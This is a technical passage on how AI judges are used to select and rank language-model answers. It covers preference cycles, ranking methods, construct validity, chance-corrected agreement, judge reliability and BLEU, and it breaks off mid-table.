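Suppose a selection ensemble has three candidate answers to a prompt, A, B, and C. The judge prefers A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.7, and C to A with probability 0.6. The choice depends on how the ensemble combines these preferences.

A knockout needs the fewest matches to choose an answer by direct comparison. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses one to pick among sampled solutions to a problem. A knockout with n candidates takes n − 1 matches, so eight candidates need seven, compared with 28 for a round robin, in which every candidate meets every other.

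In a knockout with three candidates, two meet first and the winner faces the third. If the judge always follows its majority preference and A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, A wins the final, and if C meets A first, B does. In each case, the candidate that enters last wins. The starting order can also decide the winner in larger knockouts. *Voting Profiles Admitting All Candidates as Knockout Winners* (2024) constructs majority preferences under which any candidate can win, given a suitable starting order.

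An ensemble that always lists its models in the same order therefore favours the last one. If 5% of prompts produced a cycle, the last model would win all of those instead of a third, raising its share of chosen answers by about 3 points. Noise could have a larger effect. If the judge picked the winner of each match at random, the last answer would win half the time and the other two a quarter each, because the last answer has to win only one match. Shuffling the order for each prompt removes the advantage to any particular model, but the choice on an individual prompt remains arbitrary.

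*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* found that losing a strong candidate early was rarely a problem in practice. Its example is a mathematics problem with one correct answer. In such tasks several candidates may be correct, so losing one of them often does no harm. The loss is more likely to matter when answers are open-ended. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of methods for learning from comparisons, describes a knockout algorithm that reliably finds a candidate close to the best, but its guarantee assumes strong stochastic transitivity.

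The table shows what different methods do with the same three preferences.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Knockout | The answer that enters last wins |
| Bradley–Terry on majority verdicts | All three tie |
| Bradley–Terry on probabilities | A is first, B and C tie |
| Schulze method | A, then B, then C |
| Nash averaging | All three tie |

If only the majority verdicts count, each answer has one win and one loss, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same strength. Using the probabilities breaks the tie, because A has an average win rate of 0.60 and the others have 0.45. The Schulze method, a voting rule, defines the strength of a chain of preferences as that of its weakest link. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 0.7, which is greater than the direct preference of 0.6 for C over A, so the method ranks A above C.

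When the judge's preferences among the candidate answers form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), every method has to return an answer that the judge likes less than one of the others. If a method returns A, for example, the judge would choose C over it 60% of the time. Because the judge's comparisons identify no best candidate for that prompt, we can't use them to calculate what share of the available gain the ensemble captured. We need human ratings or an answer key to determine which choice was right.

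### Round robins and Swiss pairing

A round robin reduces the effect of cycles on a ranking because a circular part helps a system against one opponent and hurts it equally against another. HodgeRank, a method that splits comparisons into a ranking and a circular remainder, makes this precise. As *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes it, the method finds the scores s that minimise

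Σ w(i, j)·((s(j) − s(i)) − Y(i, j))².

Here Y(i, j) is how often j beats i minus how often i beats j, and w(i, j) is the weight of the comparison, such as the number of verdicts. If every pair has equal weight, each system's score is its average margin against all systems, counting its margin against itself as zero, so the scores rank the systems in the same order as average win rate.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains that the ranking and the remainder are also orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total. In the triangle of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Opus, the circular part accounts for only 0.8% of the squared log odds. Researchers could publish this share beside a ranking to show how much the ranking leaves out.

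Xu, Ruis and colleagues ran a round robin among their 20 models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the preferences. With length control, this raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's human ranking to 86.3%, from 82.1% for AlpacaEval's fixed baseline. The round robin put 13 of the 190 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 17 for the fixed baseline. Without length control, the numbers were 30 and 35. Adding length control to the fixed-baseline ranking corrected 18 pairs, far more than the 4 or 5 corrected by the round robin.

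The round robin also used ten times as many comparisons, and extra data improves a ranking whether or not there are cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues did not compare the round robin with a fixed-baseline ranking based on the same number of verdicts, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than the treatment of cycles.

To reduce the number of judge calls, they propose a method based on Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. The method adds models to the ranking one at a time, comparing each first with a random opponent and then with the models closest to it in estimated strength. Ranking 20 models this way takes 65 pairings, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. At four calls per prompt, that is about 209,000 judge calls instead of 612,000. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline takes about 61,000.

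The Swiss version matched the human ranking almost as well as the full round robin. But each model faces fewer opponents, so circular effects have less chance to cancel out, and most of those opponents are close to it in strength, where GPT-4 Turbo violated transitivity most often. The Swiss version is a sensible way to place a new system on a long leaderboard. When choosing between the top two systems, a large direct comparison matters more than reducing the total number of comparisons.

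Average win rates also depend on which systems take part. Suppose A, B and C in the earlier example are whole systems with those win rates, and a developer enters two more copies of C. A's average win rate falls from 0.60 to 0.50 because it usually loses to C. B's rises from 0.45 to 0.575, which puts it in first place, although A's win rate against B has not changed. An ensemble builder who enters several versions of one system can change the order of the others.

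A fitted ranking can look more certain than the verdicts behind it. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that converts judges' verdicts into Bradley–Terry scores. On average, scores on the benchmark's criteria left about 55% of the variation in the judges' raw overall verdicts unexplained, but they explained almost all of the variation in the converted scores. Feuer and colleagues attribute this change to the conversion, which forces the ranking to be transitive. Averaging over hundreds of prompts would also remove much of the variation, so the change does not measure how many cycles the ranking hides.

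### Making the judge more consistent

Another approach is to train a judge on data without contradictions. In *ELSPR* (2025), Yu, Liu and colleagues collected verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max on answers by 14 models. They found groups of answers in which a chain of preferences leads from each answer to every other. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and deleted the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, which removed about 20% of the data.

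They then trained a small Qwen judge on the remaining verdicts and tested it on answers by seven other models. The share of answers in circular groups fell from 64.3% with the full training data to 50.5% with the remaining verdicts. Deleting 20% of the data at random instead had little overall effect. These percentages are much higher than the rates per triple because one contradiction can connect a large group and because a tie counts as a preference in both directions.

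The training made the judge considerably more consistent, but its agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. If some of the deleted contradictions came from answers with different strengths, the method also trained the judge to rank such answers consistently even though they are hard to rank.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) changes how verdicts are combined, without training. Much as Lukassen and colleagues recommend, it adds the judge's probabilities from the two orders, here for a win, a tie and a loss, and takes the most likely outcome. With GPT-4o, the share of five-answer sets containing a violation fell from 24.3% to 6.0%, and agreement with reference labels rose from 78.7% to 81.5%. Most of the original violations involved ties, and the method breaks many of those ties, so a very slight preference can become a win.

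Prompting has been less successful. In the experiment by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, giving GPT-4 Turbo a checklist reduced the number of prompts with violations from 68 to 64 for the set of three similar models. Asking it to reason before deciding made its preferences less dependent on order but increased the number of prompts with violations to 153.

Scoring each answer separately prevents cycles and needs only one call per answer. But the scores often disagree with the same judge's direct comparisons. Wang, Song and colleagues found conflicts in 23% to 37% of pairs with a five-point scale, including cases where the scores were equal but the comparison had a winner. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, reduced the rate for Llama 3.1 70B from 23.3% to 14.9%.

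A judge's scores and comparisons disagree more when the answers are similar. On the harder questions in the Sage test, where answers are similar, Feng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores agreed with its comparisons only 32.5% of the time. Direct scoring can therefore replace a visible cycle with a ranking that the judge's own comparisons would often contradict. It may also select worse answers, since Landesberg's judge captured far more of the available gain when it compared two answers than when it scored them.

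A judge that never produces a cycle can still give different rankings on different runs, as it would if it made up a new random ranking each time. *Can LLMs Rank?* therefore recommends measuring cycles within a run and agreement between runs separately. When it had three models set priorities for homeless households and emergency patients, Llama's verdicts contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most similar from run to run.

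### Rankings that allow for cycles

Nash averaging, proposed by David Balduzzi and colleagues in 2018, uses game theory to rank systems without assuming that one number per system explains every result. In the game, two players each choose a system, and the payoff depends on how often one system beats the other. The method finds a mixture of systems that no single system beats on average, then scores every system by its results against that mixture.

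With log odds as payoffs, the mixture for the earlier example is 32% A, 15% B and 53% C. All three score zero against it, so the method reports a tie where an average win rate would put A first. Adding two copies of C doesn't change the result, because the three copies split C's 53%. This makes the method hard to manipulate by entering duplicates.

When one system beats all the others, the mixture in Nash averaging consists of that system alone, and the rest are ranked by their results against it. This is the same as ranking against a fixed baseline, and it has the same drawback of doubling the effect of any circular part of the results. The scores can also change abruptly when a few verdicts near the top change, because those verdicts determine which systems are in the mixture.

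Voting rules have made little difference in the available tests. Gupta and Kumar compared average win rates with two voting rules, the Schulze method and a ranking that reverses the fewest verdicts. For two of the four judges, all three methods agreed equally well with the human ranking. Of the 28 pairs, the voting rules got one more right than average win rates did for the third judge and one fewer for the fourth.

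*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena and found that statistical models that allow intransitive preferences predicted new votes hardly any better than Bradley–Terry did. But Bradley–Terry systematically underestimated how often the stronger of two related models won. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct comparisons, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log odds of the stronger one winning were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry predicted, which turns a predicted 70% into 76%. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

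Brocai and Becker argue more generally that intransitivity is a poor guide to a judge's value. Reversing a verdict hardly affects the fit of a Bradley–Terry model when the two texts are nearly equal in quality, but affects it a lot when they are far apart. Gemma-3-4B violated transitivity on 27% of triples of school texts, compared with 11% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the two models' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on pairs far apart in quality correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy.

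This is reassuring for a ranking of texts or systems that differ widely. It doesn't help much when an ensemble chooses among good answers, since every pair may be close, or when an ensemble is compared with its own strongest member. That member may have written many of the ensemble's answers, so the two could be as closely related as two versions of one model. If so, strengths estimated from other opponents would probably understate how often the better one beats the other. A direct comparison avoids this error, and it can't produce a cycle because a cycle needs at least three systems.

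## What a judge's score measures

A judge that always prefers the longer answer gives consistent verdicts, but they measure length. Balancing the order of answers, adding prompts and checking the ranking for cycles would not reveal this problem. To claim that an ensemble gives better answers, researchers also need evidence that the judge's scores depend on quality.

### Constructs and scores

Psychologists faced this difficulty with tests of personality and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers postulate and expect to influence test performance. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they choose an operationalisation, a procedure that turns it into a score. Answer quality is also a construct, and researchers might operationalise it as the share of comparisons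 in which GPT-4 rates the ensemble's answer as more helpful. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies the distinction between construct and operationalisation to machine learning.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That is enough to say that the test predicts sweating. To say that it measures anxiety, researchers must rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Similarly, a win rate of 0.7 is enough to say that a judge preferred the ensemble's answers. Saying that those answers were better is an interpretation that needs further evidence.

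Messick (1995) argues that validity belongs to interpretations of a score, not to the test. GPT-4's verdict on the two answers about bonds, for example, was more valid as a measure of readers' taste than of accuracy. Messick names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a score leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, as when a judge rates programs on readability without checking that they run. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than what the score is meant to measure affects it, as when headings raise it.

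### Four ways a judge can fail

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. Four of them are especially useful for testing a judge of answer quality.

Content validity requires a measure to cover every relevant aspect of the construct. Suppose a judge scores legal summaries on clarity, structure and tone, but its instructions don't mention whether the summary states the court's decision correctly. An ensemble that writes smoothly but misreports rulings could outscore a clumsier, accurate baseline.

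Convergent validity requires agreement with other measures of the same construct. If a judge ranks ten systems on medical questions, its ranking should resemble one based on the errors doctors find. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence, since they can share biases. Agreement with human ratings can also be hard to interpret. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges' ratings of fluency on the same set of summaries. One paper gave the judge the definition the human raters had used, one gave a new definition, and one gave none. The rating scales differed too. A high correlation with the human ratings would not show which meaning of fluency the judge had followed.

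Discriminant validity requires scores for different qualities to differ when the qualities do. A judge fails this requirement if it marks an answer as more accurate because it is well written. Feuer and colleagues had four judges score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93. Although a strong model may do well on all five, more complete answers are often less concise, so the judges were probably scoring much the same general impression five times.

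That impression did not determine the overall verdict either. On average, the criterion scores left 55% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained, with a range from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. These are older judges on a single benchmark, and the unexplained part may be noise or criteria that the instructions did not mention. Still, when one judge supplies all the scores, an ensemble's higher scores on correctness, completeness and style may all reflect the same result.

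A score has predictive validity if it predicts an outcome that matters, which for a selection ensemble is whether the chosen answer is the best one available. The judge that Landesberg tested correlated respectably with the reference labels overall, but it picked the best of four answers only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, also found that judges were less accurate when they had to find the correct run among four to seven flawed ones than when they compared it with one flawed run at a time.

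Some of that fall occurs because the judge must get more comparisons right. If a judge prefers the correct run to any one flawed run 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will rank the correct run above all five flawed runs only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Pairwise accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge selects from a larger set.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Developers usually validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. *Reliability without Validity* compares this raw agreement with Cohen's kappa on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has human preferences between answers, JudgeBench has labels for objective correctness, and RewardBench has pairs with one preferred answer. The table shows four of the paper's 21 judges.

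| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |

Across all 21 judges, raw agreement on MT-Bench ranged from 0.788 to 0.851 and kappa from 0.376 to 0.511. The paper attributes the gap of 34 to 41 percentage points to chance agreement, but ties probably account for much of it, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them.

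A rough calculation separates the effect of including ties from the effect of correcting for chance. The paper describes the human labels on MT-Bench as balanced between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. If each label is equally common, a judge agrees with people by chance a third of the time, however often it picks each option. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.511 then implies that it agreed with people on 0.333 + 0.667 × 0.511 = 67.4% of all comparisons. Including ties would lower its score from 84.9% to 67.4%, and correcting for chance would then lower it to 51.1%, so each accounts for about half of the gap.

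The differences between benchmarks matter more for construct validity. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but came twentieth on JudgeBench. A researcher who chose it for its MT-Bench result could reasonably use it to estimate which answers people prefer, but not to decide which of two hard-to-judge answers is correct. MT-Bench is also a weak basis for choosing between judges, since neighbouring judges in its ranking differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average.

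Judges can reach a high kappa on suitable tasks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items, each with three human annotations. People had an average kappa of 0.80 with one another, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.79. Of the 36 judges whose scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 or higher, 27 also passed a test based on kappa. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount can still have a high correlation, but kappa counts each of its scores as a disagreement.

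### Asking the same judge again

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to measure how early in a solution a model could predict whether the final answer would be right. They decided in advance how closely a judge's repeated verdicts had to match, and abandoned the study because the judges did not meet that standard.

Zhu and Zhang had a judge read part of a worked solution to an arithmetic problem and estimate the probability that the solution would end correctly. Each problem had four solutions. When they repeated some of the requests in the same run, the new rankings of the four solutions had a median correlation of 0.40 with the original ones, far below their pass mark of 0.90, although the probabilities had typically changed by less than 0.007.

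The rankings were unstable because the solutions differed so little. In 84% of problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong. The two closest probabilities in a group typically differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a tiny change could reverse their order. In a simulation, 500 samples per estimate still produced a median correlation of only 0.57. The figure of 0.40 comes from 31 groups of nearly tied candidates, so it doesn't represent a judge's usual repeatability.

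Similar near-ties could occur when an ensemble selects among several samples from one model, so the selected answer might change from run to run. This does no harm if the near-tied answers are equally good, but if the judge is missing a real difference in quality, repeating the request to the judge will not help detect it.

A second judge ranked ten candidates at a time. Zhu and Zhang sent it 100 requests, then sent exactly the same requests again at least 24 hours later.

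| What had to match | Share that matched |
|---|---|
| The full ranking of ten | 78% |
| The top choice | 95% |
| The order of each pair | 98.6% |

A selection ensemble uses only the top choice, so for that purpose the judge was much more reliable than the 78% suggests. A follow-up found matching rankings 80.5% of the time on the same day and 80.0% across days, so the delay did not cause the changes. Four providers had similar problems, with medians from 74% to 88%. A likely explanation is that shared servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in each batch slightly changes how the calculations round off.

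More prompts would average out most of these random changes, but Zhu and Zhang also found a systematic error. In an early version of their test, the judge answered "A" or "B" to indicate whether a solution was correct. Swapping the meanings of the letters tended to reverse the ranking of the solutions, with a median correlation of −0.63 between the rankings before and after the swap. If each letter had always had the same meaning, the judge's preference for a letter would have looked like an assessment of the solutions.

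In a later experiment, errors of known size were planted in correct solutions. The judge could tell the wrong solutions from the right ones, but the score difference depended on the type of error, not its size. A large gap between two scores is therefore not good evidence that one answer is much better than the other.

### Reliability statistics that describe the answers

Some researchers assess judges with statistics from classical test theory, which treats a test score as a true score plus random error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that these statistics may mainly describe the set of answers. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked whether each point was present, and its output was usable for 180 answers. Zhu had decided which points to include, so the correct marks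 were known.

One common statistic, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people taking it. Here, the checklist points are the items and the answers take the place of people. If K points have an average correlation of r with one another, a standard version of the coefficient is

K·r/(1 + (K − 1)·r).

The average correlation between points in the correct marks was 0.098, so with ten points the coefficient is 0.98/1.882 = 0.52. KR-20 itself was 0.523 for the correct marks and 0.522 for the judge's marks, although 4.7% of the judge's marks were wrong. Treating 0.52 as the judge's reliability would give a perfect judge the same poor rating.

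Zhu then simulated different sets of answers while keeping the judge's error rate the same. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when they differed widely. An evaluator who tests a judge only on answers from strong ensembles will tend to get a low coefficient even if the judge is accurate. A perfect judge also scored well below 1 on two other borrowed statistics, at 0.54 to 0.68 on one and 0.75 to 0.85 on the other.

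Zhu recommends reporting how often a judge accepts points that are absent and rejects points that are present. Haiku accepted 10.4% of absent points and rejected 0.1% of present ones. These rates also show what the errors would do to a comparison. Suppose an ensemble's answers contain 80% of the required points and the baseline's contain 60%. The judge would give the ensemble

0.80 × 0.999 + 0.20 × 0.104 = 82.0%

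and the baseline 64.1%. The measured difference is 17.9 points instead of 20, so leniency slightly understates the ensemble's advantage. This holds only if the error rates are the same for both systems. If the ensemble writes more sentences that resemble a missing point without stating it, the judge may accept more of them and overstate the advantage.

### When a verdict should change

Many tests of judges make a harmless change to an answer, such as reformatting it, and check that the verdict stays the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a judge could pass every such test by never changing its verdict at all. They therefore measure two properties:

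- **Invariance** is the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that leaves the relevant quality unchanged.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of verdicts that change after an edit that changes the quality.

A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Averaging the two numbers would give both useless judges a score of 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report them separately.

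Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. For example, an edit might turn a claim about one river basin into a claim about all basins, or remove the word "may". Three people independently decided whether each edit strengthened the claim, and the researchers kept only edits whose majority label matched the intended effect. They asked seven judges for graded scores, then turned the scores into verdicts using cut-offs chosen to give each judge an invariance of at least 0.90.

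On average, the judges had an invariance of 0.945 and a sensitivity of 0.319. They kept their verdicts after nearly all harmless edits, but also after about two-thirds of the edits that made a claim too strong.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
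| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the register | No | 5.3% |
| Change the format | No | 2.9% |

Sensitivity varied widely around the average, from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The average also depends on the cut-offs, because a judge set to react to smaller differences in score would catch more overclaims but also change more verdicts after harmless edits. The judges were mostly small, cheap models assessing single sentences, so the result doesn't mean that judges miss two-thirds of all differences in quality.

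A model that combines three cautious answers into one confident paragraph may drop the hedges that made them accurate. If a judge rarely detects missing hedges, the overclaim will barely lower the ensemble's score, and the smoother prose may raise it.

Researchers can run a similar test on the answers in their own comparison, for example by adding a factual error to some baseline answers, reformatting others, and checking which verdicts change. People should decide which edits affect quality, because this is not always obvious. Chen and colleagues had meant padding to be harmless, but some of it included phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Even after they removed those phrases, the annotators disagreed so often about padding and elaboration that they left both out of the results.

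The same paper examines the labels that researchers use to validate judges. In four public datasets, a simple model that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the preferred answer in 54.7% to 67.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for human votes on MT-Bench. If a judge agrees with such labels 80% of the time, attention to style alone could account for part of its 30-point margin over guessing, so the full margin is not evidence of understanding.

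Surface features may also reflect real quality, so the simple model's success does not prove that the labels are wrong. Controls for such features can also fail. RewardBench tried to stop judges from succeeding by preferring longer answers, and as a result the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs.

### When the error follows the treatment

Judging errors that are equally common on both sides of a comparison usually shrink the measured difference, but an error that the method under test makes more common can create one. In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues reported that AI agents picked up errors from one another when they read their teammates' messages. The rate of hallucinations, or false statements, rose from 0.492 without messages to 0.658 with them. Rodrigues has since withdrawn that interpretation in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026).

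The experiments used teams of three agents. In the main task, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judge received six true facts and flagged each one that an agent's output contradicted. The hallucination rate was the share of facts flagged.

Suppose the correct destination is Barcelona and the booking agent has written "Lisbon". A planner that reads this message might write that the booking is for Lisbon but the task specifies Barcelona. The planner has caught the error, but the judge may flag its output because it contains a statement that conflicts with the correct destination. A planner that never sees the message has no error to report. Sharing messages can therefore raise the score even if the error misleads no agent.

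The agents' full outputs from the June runs had not been saved, so Rodrigues instead re-scored 1,832 outputs from a later version of the study, in which the original judge had found a similar rise. For each fact, three judges from different companies labelled whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to another source, gave the correct value or did not mention the fact. The table shows the results for trip planning with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

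| Measure | No messages | All messages shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge's flags | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Wrong values asserted or attributed | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong values attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong values asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The difference in the second row is the sum of the two differences below it. All of the increase came from agents reporting errors, while the change in asserted errors was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.046 to 0.004). When messages were shared, the planner and the advisor produced 50 outputs. Of these, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source, and one gave the correct destination.

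The planner and the advisor wrote five of every eight scored outputs, and the wrong destination affected two of the six facts, the city and its airport. If both agents always reported the error and never adopted it, the false effect would reach its maximum, raising the hallucination rate by 5/8 × 2/6 = 0.208. Their reports raised the rate by 0.204.

More trials would only have narrowed the original judge's 95% interval (0.225 to 0.305) around the wrong answer. The judge was not especially unreliable, either. When the three new judges counted every mention of a wrong value, they agreed fairly well with its flags (kappa = 0.71). The original judge had mostly followed its instructions, but they did not distinguish stating an error from reporting one.

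Agents may still sometimes adopt their teammates' errors. The main result rests on only ten trials with shared messages, and no human labels yet confirm the judges' distinction between asserting an error and attributing it. With Llama agents, two of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination. In 40 later trials per condition, sharing messages lowered the rate of asserted errors by 0.051 if both judges had to agree, but raised it by 0.016 if one judge was enough. Even that increase is a small fraction of the original 0.265.

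These agents wrote separate outputs, but the same problem can affect an ensemble's final answer. A synthesis model may write that one candidate answer dated a treaty to 1987 but that the correct year is 1989. A model answering alone has no other candidates to correct. A judge that flags every wrong date would therefore penalise the ensemble for explaining the disagreement. If the judge instead rewards any discussion of conflicting evidence, it might favour the ensemble even when its conclusion is wrong.

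Before comparing systems, researchers can look for ways the ensemble changes the text without changing its quality, then add those features to baseline answers and see whether the score changes. In this case, they would insert a sentence that correctly attributes a mistake to someone else. They should also keep every full output so they can re-score it if they later find a flaw in the scoring. Rodrigues's re-score took 5,757 judge calls and cost $2.71.

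## Where automated scores and human judgements diverge

Researchers usually look for scoring errors by comparing automated scores with human ratings. Machine translation has the longest record of such comparisons, starting with BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002.

### BLEU and its successors

BLEU counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a human reference translation. Let p1 be the share of the translation's single words that match the reference, and let p2, p3 and p4 be the shares for runs of two, three and four words. A word or run can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Then

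BLEU = B·(p1·p2·p3·p4)^(1/4).

B is a penalty for short translations. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, B is exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference is "They moved the meeting to Friday because of the storm." The table scores two translations, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Translation | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
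| They moved the meeting to Monday because of the storm | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 0.66 |
| Because of the storm, the meeting will now be on Friday | 7/11 | 4/10 | 2/9 | 1/8 | 0.29 |

The translation with the wrong day scores more than twice as high as the correct paraphrase. BLEU counts "Monday" as one wrong word in ten and "will now be on" as four. Evaluators normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out some of these chance effects.

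BLEU is also insensitive to much of a sentence's word order. The paraphrase's seven pieces ("because of the storm", "the meeting" and five single words) can be arranged in 5,040 orders, none of which scores below 0.29. "Friday be the meeting on now because of the storm will" gets the same score as the original paraphrase.

Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn argued in 2006 that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems, the entry that people rated best ranked sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped produce it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result.

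In 2020, Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn found that a metric's correlation with human ratings often depended on outliers. One or two very bad systems, which almost any metric can identify, could make a metric look reliable even if it ranked the other systems poorly.

Many newer metrics are language models that developers train on human ratings, so they can recognise a good paraphrase. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version of MetricX built on the open model Gemma 3. It is still unclear which kind of tool is best. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at scoring whole systems, but baseline metrics with a reference translation did better on individual segments.

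### Agreement on items and on systems

A judge that makes many mistakes on individual prompts can still rank systems correctly, because random errors average out. Suppose system A's answer is better than system B's on a share w of prompts, and the judge gets each verdict right with probability a. The judge will on average give A a win rate of

0.5 + (2a − 1)·(w − 0.5).

If w is 0.55 and the judge is right 70% of the time, A's win rate under this judge is 0.52. The judge's errors shrink A's lead but don't reverse it. The judge will put A ahead about 90% of the time with 1,000 prompts, and almost always with 5,000.

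Now suppose another judge is right 90% of the time, but all its errors favour B. A's win rate is then 0.45. This judge is much more accurate on individual prompts, but it ranks the two systems in the wrong order, and adding prompts only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Remeli and Hardt found a case in which very poor grading still produced a fairly good ranking. They asked Gemma 3 27B to grade answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without an answer key. It marked 91.3% of attempted answers as correct, although even the three most accurate models were right only about half the time. But it marked 8% to 22% of the three weakest models' answers as incorrect, compared with 1% to 2% for the three strongest. Its ranking of the models therefore had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the true ranking.

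In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested on a larger scale how well judges rank systems. They had 48 judges score answers by 63 systems to 500 prompts, then compared the resulting rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Forty of the judges were ten language models, each prompted in four ways. The other eight were reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a tau of 0.83, so it put about 8.5% of pairs of systems in the wrong order. One reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o.

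Judges that did better on RewardBench, a test of individual verdicts, were not always better at ranking systems. Some reward models may have fitted RewardBench too closely, but judges' biases for or against particular systems also contributed. Most judges overrated a model called Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated an early version of GPT-4, which humans ranked 27th and judges ranked 38th at the median. The more a judge's bias varied between systems, the worse its ranking tended to be (a correlation of −0.56).

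How a judge was asked to rate answers mattered almost as much as which model was the judge. Judges ranked systems better when they scored each answer from 0 to 100, or from "very bad" to "very good", than when they compared it with an answer from GPT-4. Landesberg found that comparison worked better than scoring for choosing among answers to a single prompt. Coarse scores that tie within a prompt can still separate systems when averaged over 500 prompts. An ensemble might therefore do best to select answers by direct comparison, even if its evaluators rank systems by scoring answers individually.

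Gera and colleagues also found that some judges exaggerated the gap between strong and weak systems. When people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. The judge may be relying on simple cues that distinguish strong systems, or the human votes may be noisy. By the formula above, random mistakes in one in eight votes would make a true win rate of 0.9 appear as 0.8. In either case, a win rate of 0.9 from such a judge does not mean that 90% of users would choose the ensemble's answer.

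### The order of the best systems

A high correlation between a judge's scores and human scores across many systems is weak evidence that the judge ranks the top few correctly. Suppose that people give ten systems scores of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 81 and 82, and a judge gives the same scores except that it swaps the 80 and the 82. The Pearson correlation is still above 0.999, but the judge ranks the top three systems in reverse order.

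| Measure of agreement | All ten systems | Top three |
|---|---|---|
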